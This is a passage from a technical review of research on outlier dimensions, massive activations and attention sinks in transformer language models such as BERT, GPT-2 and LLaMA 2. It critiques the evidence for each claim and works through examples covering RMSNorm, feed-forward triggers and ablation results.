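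In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the value of the dimension that stands out most depends heavily on the text. This is a serious problem for the idea that the dimension stands out because its value is constant.

In BERT, the dimension with the highest variance is often not the most useful one. On QNLI, using that dimension alone loses more than 22% of the full model's accuracy, while using only the dimension with the fifth-highest variance loses just 0.56%. BERT's best dimension for a task had, on average, higher variance than 97% of the others, so about 20 dimensions varied more.

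The figures for the best dimension are probably somewhat optimistic. In the published table, that dimension appears to have been chosen from hundreds by its score on the validation data, so the score would partly reflect luck. On RTE, a small dataset, RoBERTa's best dimension even beats the full model by 4.09%.

Rudman and colleagues also found that dimensions with higher variance usually classify better, except on RTE and MRPC in some models. Fine-tuning would produce much of this correlation by itself. In a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a dimension that is +2 for every positive review and −2 for every negative one has a variance of 4 from that difference alone. The method also slightly favours high-variance dimensions, because the thresholds are 0.5 apart. If all of a dimension's values lie within 0.4 of the average, only the threshold at the average can divide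 the texts.

According to the paper's abstract, the value in a single outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions". The experiment shows that a separate rule can predict the answer from one dimension, but not that the model's own classifier relies on that dimension. To test that, the researchers would have to change the value and see whether the model's answer changed.

### Size and variance

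The average squared size of a dimension's values has two parts:

average of x² = (average of x)² + variance of x

A dimension that is 50 in every text has an average square of 2,500, all from its squared mean. The dimension that is −2 for negative reviews and +2 for positive ones has an average square of only 4, all from its variance. If the average variance in the model is 0.5, only the second dimension is an outlier by Rudman and colleagues' criterion.

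A massive activation at a special token is therefore close to the opposite of what this study looked for. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* instead selected dimensions by size, so it could pick one that hardly varied.

Confusion between the two measures has affected a wider debate about whether uneven representations harm language models. Researchers often measured unevenness by the average cosine similarity between vectors, which is close to 1 when the vectors point in roughly the same direction. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, object that this mostly measures how far the average vector is from zero. Isotropy, or evenness, depends on the variances and correlations of the dimensions, which do not change when every vector shifts by the same amount.

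Suppose that 768-dimensional vectors all have the value 50 in one dimension, while the other 767 dimensions vary independently around zero with a variance of 1. The average cosine similarity is about 0.77, which makes the vectors look very unevenly distributed. Subtracting the average vector lowers the similarity to about zero but doesn't change the variance of any dimension, including the one that seemed to dominate, whose variance is zero throughout.

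The same distinction applies to LayerNorm. Its gain multiplies a dimension's variance by the gain squared, but its bias shifts the dimension's value by the same amount for every text, which leaves the variance unchanged. The extreme biases that helped identify dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT-base would not by themselves make either dimension an outlier here, so we can't assume that these are the two outlier dimensions the paper counts in the original BERT.

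In GPT-2, fine-tuning raised the variance of the existing outlier dimensions but lowered their average values. A researcher could therefore conclude that these dimensions had become more or less prominent, depending on whether they ranked dimensions by variance or by average size.

The extra variance may be useful. Rudman and Eickhoff added a term to the fine-tuning loss that rewarded either more even or less even variance, and tested it on three models and nine tasks. Making the variance less even usually improved performance. Their measure first rotates the data onto its principal components, so it does not show whether the added variance falls in a few individual dimensions or in combinations of many.

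### Which token the vectors come from

Rudman and colleagues measured these dimensions in "sentence embeddings" from the last layer, but they don't specify whether these embeddings come from the first token, the last token or an average over all tokens. We would need to know this to connect the dimensions to special tokens.

For the BERT-style models, the classification token is a reasonable guess, because classifiers usually read its row. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) used this set-up for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. RoBERTa has a start token in place of [CLS].

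GPT-2's classifier must use the vector from a later token or an average, because the first token cannot attend to anything after it. No classifier could get 91.69% of film reviews right from the first word alone. The usual choice is the last token, which is part of the review unless the researchers add an end marker. If the study used the last token without an end marker, GPT-2's recurring dimensions, the clearest example in the study, do not depend on measuring a special token.

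The hypothesis would be more plausible if activations were averaged over tokens, because a special token could then make a dimension an outlier. Suppose a start token always has the value 1,000 in one dimension and every other token has 0. The average is 100 in a ten-token text and 20 in a fifty-token text, so the dimension varies between texts even though each token's value is constant. But the dimension would then mainly reflect the length of the text, which is a poor guide to whether a review is positive, so it could not explain GPT-2's accuracy.

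Even if the vectors do come from [CLS], a study that reads one position per text cannot separate the effect of the position from that of the dimension. A dimension that varies at every token can have exactly the same values at [CLS] as one that varies only there. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to record the same dimension at [SEP] and at several ordinary words, then check whether it was still an outlier.

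How much fine-tuning appears to change a model depends on which position is examined. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CoLA, the grammar task, and trained probes to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. After fine-tuning, accuracy in layers 7 to 12 rose by an average of 4.73 percentage points when the probes used the [CLS] row, but by only 1.45 when they used the average of all rows. Looking only at [CLS] would therefore exaggerate how much the whole hidden state had changed.

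### Inheritance from pre-training

The same dimensions could stand out across tasks because the fine-tuned models inherited them from pre-training, even if special tokens had nothing to do with them. Rudman and colleagues varied the task and the fine-tuning seed, but all 20 copies of BERT started from the same pre-trained weights.

This explanation requires fine-tuning to leave much of the model unchanged, and there is good evidence that it does. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) grouped tokens by their labels, such as noun and verb, and measured the distance between every pair of groups before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning preserved the arrangement of the groups, those that started far apart should still be far apart. In BERT-base, the correlation between the two sets of distances stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers.

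The groups did move, but much less in the lower layers. In a two-dimensional plot of their movements during fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging, layer 2 spanned about 4 by 6 units and layer 12 about 25 by 20. Mosbach and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning changed probing accuracy mainly in the higher layers of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The pattern varies by task. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) reported in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that training on dependency parsing alters most of BERT, while training on MNLI has a much shallower effect.

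These studies measured representations, not weights, and didn't track individual dimensions. Zhou and Srikumar's correlation would also be the same if every distance doubled. Still, the studies suggest that fine-tuning changes the last layer the most, which would make it a demanding place for Rudman and colleagues to look for inherited dimensions.

After fine-tuning, DistilBERT's four most common outlier dimensions were the same as BERT's. Two independent random choices of four dimensions out of 768 would match about once in 14 billion tries. Rudman and colleagues take the match as a sign that outlier dimensions survive distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. But DistilBERT's developers also initialised it with half of BERT's layers, so each of its dimensions corresponded to the same-numbered dimension in BERT from the start.

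Separate pre-training runs do not produce the same outlier dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues examined checkpoints of a BERT-base with outliers at dimensions 218 and 674 instead of 308 and 381. It was one of five models that other researchers had pre-trained from different random starting weights. Its outliers were at the same two dimensions in every checkpoint of a two-million-step run. The outlier dimensions seem to depend on the details of the pre-training run and then to stay fixed.

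Rudman and colleagues used a different criterion, so the two results are not fully comparable. A better test would be to fine-tune each of those five BERT models on the same five tasks and apply the variance criterion to every copy. If the outlier dimensions are inherited from pre-training, they should match among copies of the same pre-trained model and differ between models, whatever the task.

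Inheritance also cannot by itself explain the 60 or more dimensions that became outliers only after BERT's fine-tuning. Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning pushes groups with different labels further apart, which is probably why these dimensions emerged. The added variance would then come from the task, although the shared starting weights could still influence which dimensions it appears in.

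Inheritance also doesn't explain how the original outliers arose. Zhao, Singh and colleagues, in *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties*, also describe outlier dimensions that emerge during pre-training, and extend earlier findings about them to instruction-tuned models. A special token could help create such a dimension during pre-training, and every fine-tuned copy could then inherit it. The copies would agree because they share weights, and they might still agree on texts without the token.

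#### How few directions fine-tuning needs

Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, give another reason to think that fine-tuning makes limited changes. They fine-tuned BERT-base in the ordinary way and saved its weights after every epoch, or pass through the training data. From 32 of these saved versions (64 for MNLI), they calculated the main directions in which each layer's weights had moved. Then they went back to the original weights and fine-tuned again, but allowed each layer to move only along those directions:

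new weights = original weights + V · t

The columns of V are the saved directions, and t is a list of numbers, usually 32 of them, that set how far to move along each direction. This is a severe restriction, because a layer of BERT-base has about seven million parameters. Only the word embeddings and the final classifier were trained without it.

| Average GLUE score | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
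| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.13 | 85.43 |
| Directions from the same task | 81.21 | 84.40 |
| Random directions | 72.54 | 71.13 |
| Layers frozen | 69.81 | 57.04 |

The restricted versions lost only about one point. This is less surprising given that Zhang and colleagues had to complete a full fine-tuning run on the same task to find the directions. The weights could still change a lot, because they could move a long way along each of the few directions.

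Zhang and colleagues tested whether different tasks use the same directions. They built a shared set of eight directions from one fine-tuned model per task, and BERT scored 82.48 with it, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning. When they left out the model for the task being tested, the score fell to 76.47. Random directions gave 70.82, so the other seven tasks supplied about half of ordinary fine-tuning's gain over random directions. Within the shared set, the tasks moved the weights quite differently, with low cosine similarity between their updates.

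Rudman and colleagues suggest that different tasks store their knowledge in small, highly similar subspaces. Zhang and colleagues' results fit a weaker claim, that tasks share some directions but also need their own. However, Rudman and colleagues studied activations, while Zhang and colleagues studied changes in weights.

Zhang and colleagues also report "outlier dimensions", but they mean individual weights that change unusually much during the restricted fine-tuning. Each is one of the seven million parameters in a layer, not one of the 768 columns of the hidden state. Disabling the top one in every layer had almost no effect. Disabling about 0.3% of the parameters, or roughly 250,000, reduced BERT's accuracy on MNLI to 33.64%, which is no better than guessing. These results don't directly show whether a column such as 308 has large activations.

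### Other meanings of stability

Here, a dimension is stable if it stands out in every fine-tuned copy. Research on fine-tuning more often uses "stable" to mean that scores are similar across runs. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) defines stability as the standard deviation of a model's performance when only the random seed changes. With BERT-large, some seeds produce a good classifier, while others produce one no better than always choosing the most common answer.

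Earlier researchers had blamed failed fine-tuning runs on small datasets or catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a model learned earlier. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow tested both explanations and rejected them. When they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each, many more runs failed. But the failures almost disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, so the number of steps mattered more than the number of examples. Failed runs did become worse at predicting hidden words, but resetting about the top ten of the 24 layers to their original weights often restored this ability.

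They instead blame vanishing gradients, which are training signals so weak that the lower layers barely change. In failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed close to that of random guessing. They recommend smaller steps at the start of training, or longer training with a lower learning rate. Some variation remains even among successful runs, because models with almost the same training loss can perform differently on new examples.

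Either kind of stability can easily occur without the other. A failed run barely changes the lower layers, so their large dimensions should match the original model's very closely, even though the classifier is useless. Successful runs can have nearly identical scores while encoding the answer across different dimensions. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow saw no instability in BERT-base, and the BERT that Rudman and colleagues used has the same 768 dimensions, so failed runs are unlikely to explain its many new outliers.

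Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, use "stable" in another sense. They trained probes to distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators, using the [CLS] rows of all 12 layers of an unchanged BERT-base. These rows contain 9,216 numbers per text, which they call neurons. For each generator, they fitted 15 probes designed to use few neurons, with different seeds and data splits, and called a neuron stable if at least 12 of the 15 probes selected it. Each generator had between 45 and 62 stable neurons.

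This has little bearing on the hypothesis. The probe selected neurons because they were useful in combination, not because they were large or variable, and the experiment involved no fine-tuning and covered only the [CLS] position. The comparison between generators is slightly more relevant. On average, two generators shared about 7% of their combined stable neurons, 24 times more than chance but still a small overlap. The most useful dimensions of the [CLS] row were mostly different, even though the weights were identical and the tasks nearly identical.

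## The first token in LLaMA 2

In fine-tuned GPT-2, the values in the dimensions that stood out varied a lot from text to text. LLaMA 2, by contrast, has large values that hardly change. They always occur in the same few dimensions and at the start of the text, where many models have a special token, and the model's performance collapses without them. This is better evidence for the hypothesis's first claim than anything in BERT, but almost any ordinary word in first place also gets the large values.

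### Four activations out of 40,000

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave LLaMA 2 7B short sentences and examined the activations in a middle layer. The model has 4,096 dimensions, so a ten-token sentence has about 40,000 activations per layer. At most four were massive, all in dimensions 1415 and 2533. Two were at the first token and two at the first full stop or line break. In texts without either, only the two at the first token appeared.

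In one hidden state, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. LLaMA 2 13B had only two massive activations, in dimensions 2100 and 4743, both at the first token. They reached 1,264 and 781, and the next largest value was 51. In the 7B model, the massive activations appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

Sun, Chen and colleagues measured how much the largest activations vary between texts, using 100 passages of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. In the 7B model, the largest activation averaged 2556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0, both about 5.5% of the average in magnitude. In the 13B model, the averages were −1277.5 and −787.8, with standard deviations of about 1%.

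The researchers had switched off the start token, which would have made the first row identical in all 100 passages. Because the passages could begin with different words, the small spread suggests that very different words get nearly the same two values when they come first.

### Setting the values to zero or to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues then set the massive activations either to zero or to their averages over the 100 passages. They did this only in the hidden state where the activations first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The table shows perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five benchmarks of common sense, reading and science.

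| | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy (%) | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these benchmarks, so zeroing at most four numbers per text leaves the 7B model with no useful ability. Replacing the same numbers with their averages has almost no effect.

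Kovaleva and colleagues' ablations of BERT could not show which tokens mattered, or whether the model depended on information or just on a large constant. In LLaMA 2, removing a few individual activations is enough to ruin the model, which depends on their large size but not on their small variations. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that these activations act as biases, constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

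Their other control is weaker. They zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size, which did no harm, but changing 0.2 to 0 is a much smaller change than changing 2,557 to 0. A fairer comparison would make an equally large change to a different activation.

### How normalisation makes the tokens look alike

In LLaMA 2, RMSNorm rescales each row before an attention block reads it, and this step turns two large numbers into a nearly constant row. Suppose the first token's row has one entry of 2,557, one of −1,507 and 4,094 entries of about 0.2:

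RMS = √((2,557² + 1,507² + 4,094 × 0.2²) / 4,096) ≈ 46.4

Before the gain is applied, dividing by the RMS of 46.4 turns the large entries into about 55 and −32.5, and each of the others into about 0.004. In an ordinary row with entries of about 0.2, the RMS is about 0.2, so the entries become about 1. The entries that distinguish "Summer" from any other first word are therefore about 230 times smaller than they would be in an ordinary row.

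RMSNorm also removes most of the remaining 5.5% variation. If a different first word has values one standard deviation closer to zero, 2,416 and −1,424, the RMS falls to 43.8 and the normalized values are again about 55 and −32.5. This requires the two values to grow and shrink together, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that they keep nearly fixed ratios.

The full stop appears to end up with the same row as the first token. If the 802 and 477 in the earlier example were at the full stop or line break, the RMS there would be about 14.6, and dividing by it would give the two entries magnitudes of about 55.0 and 32.7. These are almost identical to the magnitudes at the first token, even though the original values were less than a third as large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the similarity directly in LLaMA 2 7B and found that the rows of such tokens point in different directions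 before the massive activations appear and in nearly the same direction afterwards.

#### From similar rows to a constant output

Each attention head multiplies the normalised row by learned matrices to produce a value vector and a key, which determines how much attention the token gets. When only two entries of the normalised row matter, the key is roughly 55 times one row of the key matrix minus 32.5 times another. Every first word gets nearly the same key, so the head can learn queries that match that key in any text.

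Sun, Chen and colleagues found this pattern from layer 3 onwards in LLaMA 2 7B. Attention scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while those for the two tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. Softmax turns that gap into a large share of attention for those two tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) adds that the first token's keys are much shorter than those of other tokens, so its high scores come from the direction of its keys rather than their length.

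The output of a head at token k then has two parts:

output at k = contribution of tokens with massive activations + contribution of all other tokens

In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the first part comes from "Summer" and the first full stop. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that it was nearly identical at every later token. It was also very similar across four other short texts in each of the three layers they checked (3, 15 and 30), so the head is in effect adding a constant vector.

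An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, found large values in the same two dimensions of LLaMA 2 7B but disagree about their purpose. The share of attention that such tokens receive varies from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens, and their value vectors are comparatively small. With a single sink that receives a share s of the attention, the output is:

output = s · v_sink + (1 − s) · (weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors)

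If v_sink is close to zero, the sink mainly scales the rest of the head's output by (1 − s), which falls from 0.8 to 0.05 as s rises from 20% to 95%. The sink would then reduce the head's output when the context offers little of use. An and colleagues therefore call the outliers context-aware scaling factors rather than fixed biases.

Both descriptions could be right, because the activation can stay constant while the attention it attracts varies. The test with averages cannot distinguish between them, since it fixes the activations but lets the attention vary. The constant activation matters more for the hypothesis, and An and colleagues do not dispute that the large values recur in fixed dimensions.

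### A special token or just the first one

Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted the models they examined into three groups according to where the massive activations occur.

| Location | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first full stop or line break | LLaMA 2 7B and its chat version |
| First token, punctuation and some words with little meaning | LLaMA 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

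The words in the last group include "and", "from" and "of". We would expect roughly the opposite if the claim about semantically central words were right. LLaMA 2 70B also has massive activations at some numbers, such as "2", but only in certain contexts, including dates.

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models use the first token because every training text has one and all later tokens can attend to it. In the RMSNorm example, normalization nearly erases everything else in the row, so overwriting a word like "of" would lose less information than overwriting a more meaningful word. This loss might also explain why the large values do not appear in the first layer. The early layers could pass a word's meaning on to other tokens before the model overwrites its row. The researchers did not test these suggestions.

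Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations in LLaMA 2 7B and 13B appear at the first position, in the same dimensions, whether that position holds the start token or a word. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the 32,000 entries in LLaMA 2 7B's vocabulary, and all but 113 produced massive activations when placed first, though they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts that the training data barely covers.

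In LLaMA 2, the large activations depend mainly on a token's position, and the special token has them because it comes first. The first token probably gets them because it can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks process it the same way in every text.

#### Models that need the start token

*House of Cards* (2024) reports that an ordinary first word does not always trigger massive activations in Mistral 7B. A start token does, and the first punctuation mark then loses the massive activations it had. When Sun, Chen and colleagues added a start token to Mixtral, some of the massive activations moved to it and others stayed where they were.

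The start token matters most for massive activations in Google's Gemma models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested a broad range of models with and without it. Without the token, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had no massive activations, and those in three Gemma 3 models were much smaller.

Training practice may explain the difference. In their start-token experiment, Barbero and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. They measured the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 30%.

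| Start token in training | Start token in test | Heads with a sink (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 65.2 | 2.70 |
| Always first | Yes | 90.8 | 2.69 |
| Always first | No | 0.05 | 7.56 |

The table comes from models whose tokens could attend to earlier documents in the same training sequence. Barbero and colleagues also trained a model whose tokens could attend only within their own document, with a start token before each document. Removing the token lowered that model's sink rate from 83.3% to 50.2% but barely changed its loss (2.67 to 2.68).

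The experiment measured only attention, but it suggests why Gemma needs the start token and LLaMA 2 does not. A model trained with that token always in first position can come to depend on it.

### Other large dimensions, and fine-tuning

In LLaMA 2, massive activations occur in different dimensions from outlier features, which are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues searched for outlier features using a rule from earlier work on compression. A dimension had to exceed 6 in magnitude in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 passages. They found 10 such dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which had massive activations.

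Part of this result follows from the rule, because two tokens out of 4,096 are about 0.05%, too few to make a dimension qualify however large their values. The result does show that dimensions 1415 and 2533 are not also large at many other tokens. The 35 outlier features must be large at hundreds of tokens in a long passage, so the first token cannot explain them. This is a problem for the third claim of the hypothesis, since LLaMA 2 has many dimensions that stand out for some other reason.

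The separation may occur only in some models. In Roh and colleagues' example from Gemma 2, dimension 334 was large at both the start token and ordinary words.

#### After instruction tuning

Sun, Chen and colleagues also examined chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral models, which are trained further to respond to requests (instruction tuning). The massive activations were largely at the same positions as in the base models and had similar values, except in Mixtral, which no longer had them at the line break.

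This evidence supports the inheritance explanation, but it is more limited than Rudman and colleagues' evidence from 20 fine-tuned copies of each model. It consists mostly of example sentences, covers only one tuned version per model, and does not compare tasks.

Mistral 7B and Mixtral both have massive activations in dimension 2070, which led Sun, Chen and colleagues to suspect that Mixtral started from Mistral's weights. LLaMA 2 7B has the same number of dimensions, 4,096, but its massive activations are in dimensions 1415 and 2533. All three models have massive activations at the first token, so the token's position cannot determine which dimensions become large. That seems to depend on the particular pre-training run.

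The learned normalisation parameters may also be involved. In 2023, Jun Zhao and colleagues found an extreme normalisation weight in LLaMA 2 13B, and zeroing it badly damaged the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that this weight belongs to dimension 2100, which also has a massive activation. A normalisation weight cannot by itself put a large value in one row of the hidden state, but it can change how strongly later blocks respond to that value.

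### Why models attend to the first token

The attention that goes to the first token serves some purpose. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarises the experiment by Xiao and colleagues that gave attention sinks their name. They wanted to process long texts efficiently by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens were dropped. Keeping four of them brought perplexity back down, although those tokens carried almost no meaning.

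That paper also describes two interpretations of sinks. A sink may be a null position, like the no-op Clark and colleagues proposed for [SEP], or a place where the model stores information to use later. The second interpretation is hard to believe for the first token of a generative model, which cannot receive information from the tokens after it, but a later full stop could store such information. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation often gathers context from the words before it, so it cannot always serve only to absorb spare attention.

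One head in Gemma 7B fits the null interpretation well. Barbero and colleagues found that it attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token.

#### Too much mixing

Barbero and colleagues also offer a more general explanation. Every attention block mixes information between tokens, so after many layers, or over a long text, the tokens' vectors could become too similar for the model to tell apart. Sinks would slow this mixing by drawing attention away from ordinary tokens.

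Their mathematical argument considers how much a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers. Leaving out details about multiple heads and residual connections, the limit has this form:

effect of i on j ≤ Cᴸ × (sum over all paths from i to j of the attention weights multiplied along the path)

C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. If a sink cuts the attention weights between ordinary tokens to a tenth of their size, a path that passes between those tokens three times contributes a thousandth as much. But this is an upper limit, and the actual effect could be far below it with or without a sink.

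Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the change through Gemma 7B. It spread to other tokens much more when they removed the start token. This fits the theory, but Owen and colleagues found that removing the start token makes every Gemma model they tested worse at prediction. The change may therefore have spread further because the model was running under conditions it wasn't trained for.

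The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, since more layers mean more mixing. In Meta's LLaMA 3.1 family, 46.0% of heads in the 8B model gave the start token more than 80% of their attention, compared with 73.5% in the 70B model and 78.3% in the 405B model. These models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, but they also differ in width and number of heads, so depth may not be the cause.

#### Long and short contexts

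Training on longer sequences should also strengthen sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on sequences of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token sequences and much more common in those trained on longer ones.

However, an experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggests otherwise. They trained 7-billion-parameter models and controlled how much preceding text the models had for each prediction that counted towards the training loss.

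| Context lengths in the training loss | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1 | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0 | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2 | 7,193 | 10.6 |

Training only on long contexts nearly eliminated the sinks. If models needed sinks mainly to handle long contexts, this training should have preserved or strengthened them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks help a head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction.

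The two results can be partly reconciled. Barbero and colleagues changed only the maximum length, so all of their models still learned to make predictions from short contexts. A sink might be useful because the same head has to work with both ten tokens and two thousand. But the second experiment still counts against the stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts.

Attention sinks and massive activations can change in opposite directions. Leaving out contexts shorter than 1,024 tokens reduced the sink rate by more than two-thirds, while the largest activation grew tenfold. A larger activation therefore does not mean that its token receives more attention.

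#### A separate job for the large values

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens and that massive activations reduce mixing between those tokens and the sink.

If every later token gives 60% of its attention to a first token such as "Summer", each would normally absorb a lot of information about summer. The massive activations prevent this because they cause RMSNorm to shrink everything else in the first token's row almost to zero, so the later tokens receive nearly the same constant whatever the first word was.

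The paper also reports that removing the sink token's value vector can restore attention sinks even after the massive activations have been completely suppressed, which fits this idea. If the first token adds nothing to the attention output, attending to it is harmless and the model doesn't need to overwrite its row. Overwriting is a better reason for large values at an ordinary first word than at a fixed start token, which has no content to erase.

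*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, 2026) proposes that models process text in three stages, in which tokens mix broadly in the early layers, massive activations limit mixing in the middle layers, and the late layers refine the result. LLaMA 2 7B roughly fits this pattern, but its massive activations begin so early that they leave only one or two layers for broad mixing. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) instead proposes that massive activations regulate the training signals that attention sinks concentrate.

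All of these accounts require only a token that every later token can attend to and whose content the model can do without, so the first token doesn't need to have a special meaning.

### Newer models

Owen and colleagues repeated the zero and average tests on more models, this time with the start token. They calculated separate averages for the first token and for later tokens. The table shows perplexity on WikiText for some of these models.

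| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| OLMo 7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing massive activations with their average values was harmless in almost every model, so they are nearly constant in many models besides LLaMA 2. Zeroing them ruined several models but made almost no difference to Phi-4 or Gemma 3 12B. OLMo 2 7B had no massive activations at all, which shows that a language model can be capable without them.

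Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be damaged. The damage tended to be worse in models where the values rose quickly in the first layers, stayed flat and fell quickly at the end, as in LLaMA 2 7B. Gemma 7B was an exception, with severe damage but a different pattern.

They also found massive activations at words with more meaning, such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Falcon 7B. This is the most direct evidence for large values at content words, and it contradicts the idea that only the first token, punctuation and words with little meaning can have them. But they do not show that these words were central to their sentences, or that the same words would have large values in other sentences.

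Some newer models combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* reports that the sinks in these models still include the first token, punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", and that the first token is the most common. However, the sink tokens rank lower by activation size, and less consistently, than in a comparable model with only ordinary attention. The token with the largest activation also changes more often from one layer to the next. The biggest sink and the biggest activation may therefore be at different tokens in these models.

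Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) studied models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They found that leaving out dominant dimensions of this kind improved their predictions of how a word's average representation changes from layer to layer. We would expect this if the large values carry little information about the word itself.

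DeepSeek-V4 has a built-in sink, a learned parameter that can absorb spare attention without using any token. The first token can still receive substantial attention, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*.

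## How the large values arise and how training can remove them

In LLaMA 2, nearly any word at the start of a text gets massive activations, always in the same few dimensions. In most models examined, one or two early feed-forward blocks produce these values, and the weights of those blocks determine which dimensions become large. Researchers have also trained models that never develop such large values, which makes it possible to test whether attention sinks depend on them.

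### A block that squares its input

A feed-forward block processes each token's row separately. In LLaMA-style models it computes

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the token's normalised row. In LLaMA 2 7B, W_gate and W_up each turn its 4,096 numbers into 11,008. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The block then multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙), and W_down turns the result back into 4,096 numbers, which the residual connection adds to the hidden state. Both lists grow with x, so doubling a large input can roughly quadruple the output.

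Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations of LLaMA 2 7B to the feed-forward block in layer 2. For the few dimensions that become massive, they found that the block's output is approximately

output in dimension k ≈ λₖ · (s · x)²

The vector s is a trigger direction, and λₖ is a constant that depends only on the weights. The large dimensions have a far larger λₖ than the others and nearly the same trigger direction, so they become large together, in nearly fixed ratios.

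Squaring makes the block very selective, because a token whose cosine with the trigger s is ten times larger gets a value a hundred times larger. A normalised row of 4,096 numbers has a length of about 64 before the gain, so the squared term is 1,024 when the cosine between the row and s is 0.5, but only about 10 when the cosine is 0.05.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the trigger to a single dimension of the block's input. They gave LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, sequences of five random tokens without a start token. One sequence began with the Czech word "stejně". At the input to the critical block, that token's row had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894, and every other entry in the row was below 2 in magnitude. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in that dimension.

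To test whether dimension 894 was the cause, they replaced the input with random numbers and moved the largest one into that dimension. The block produced massive activations, but it did not when they moved the same number into dimension 0 or 1742. The random inputs did not come from any token, so the response must come from the weights.

They also derived what happens when the value v in the gating dimension is large:

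output ≈ v² · (a weighted sum of columns of W_down)

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column accounts for almost the entire sum, and that column already has the shape of the massive activations, with a few large entries and many small ones. By this formula, a value of 8.8 produces about 77 times the output of a value of 1. In the other models, the sum comes mainly from two or three columns with similar shapes.

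| Model | Layer | Gating dimension | Value that triggers the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | high |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2 | 310 | high |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | high |
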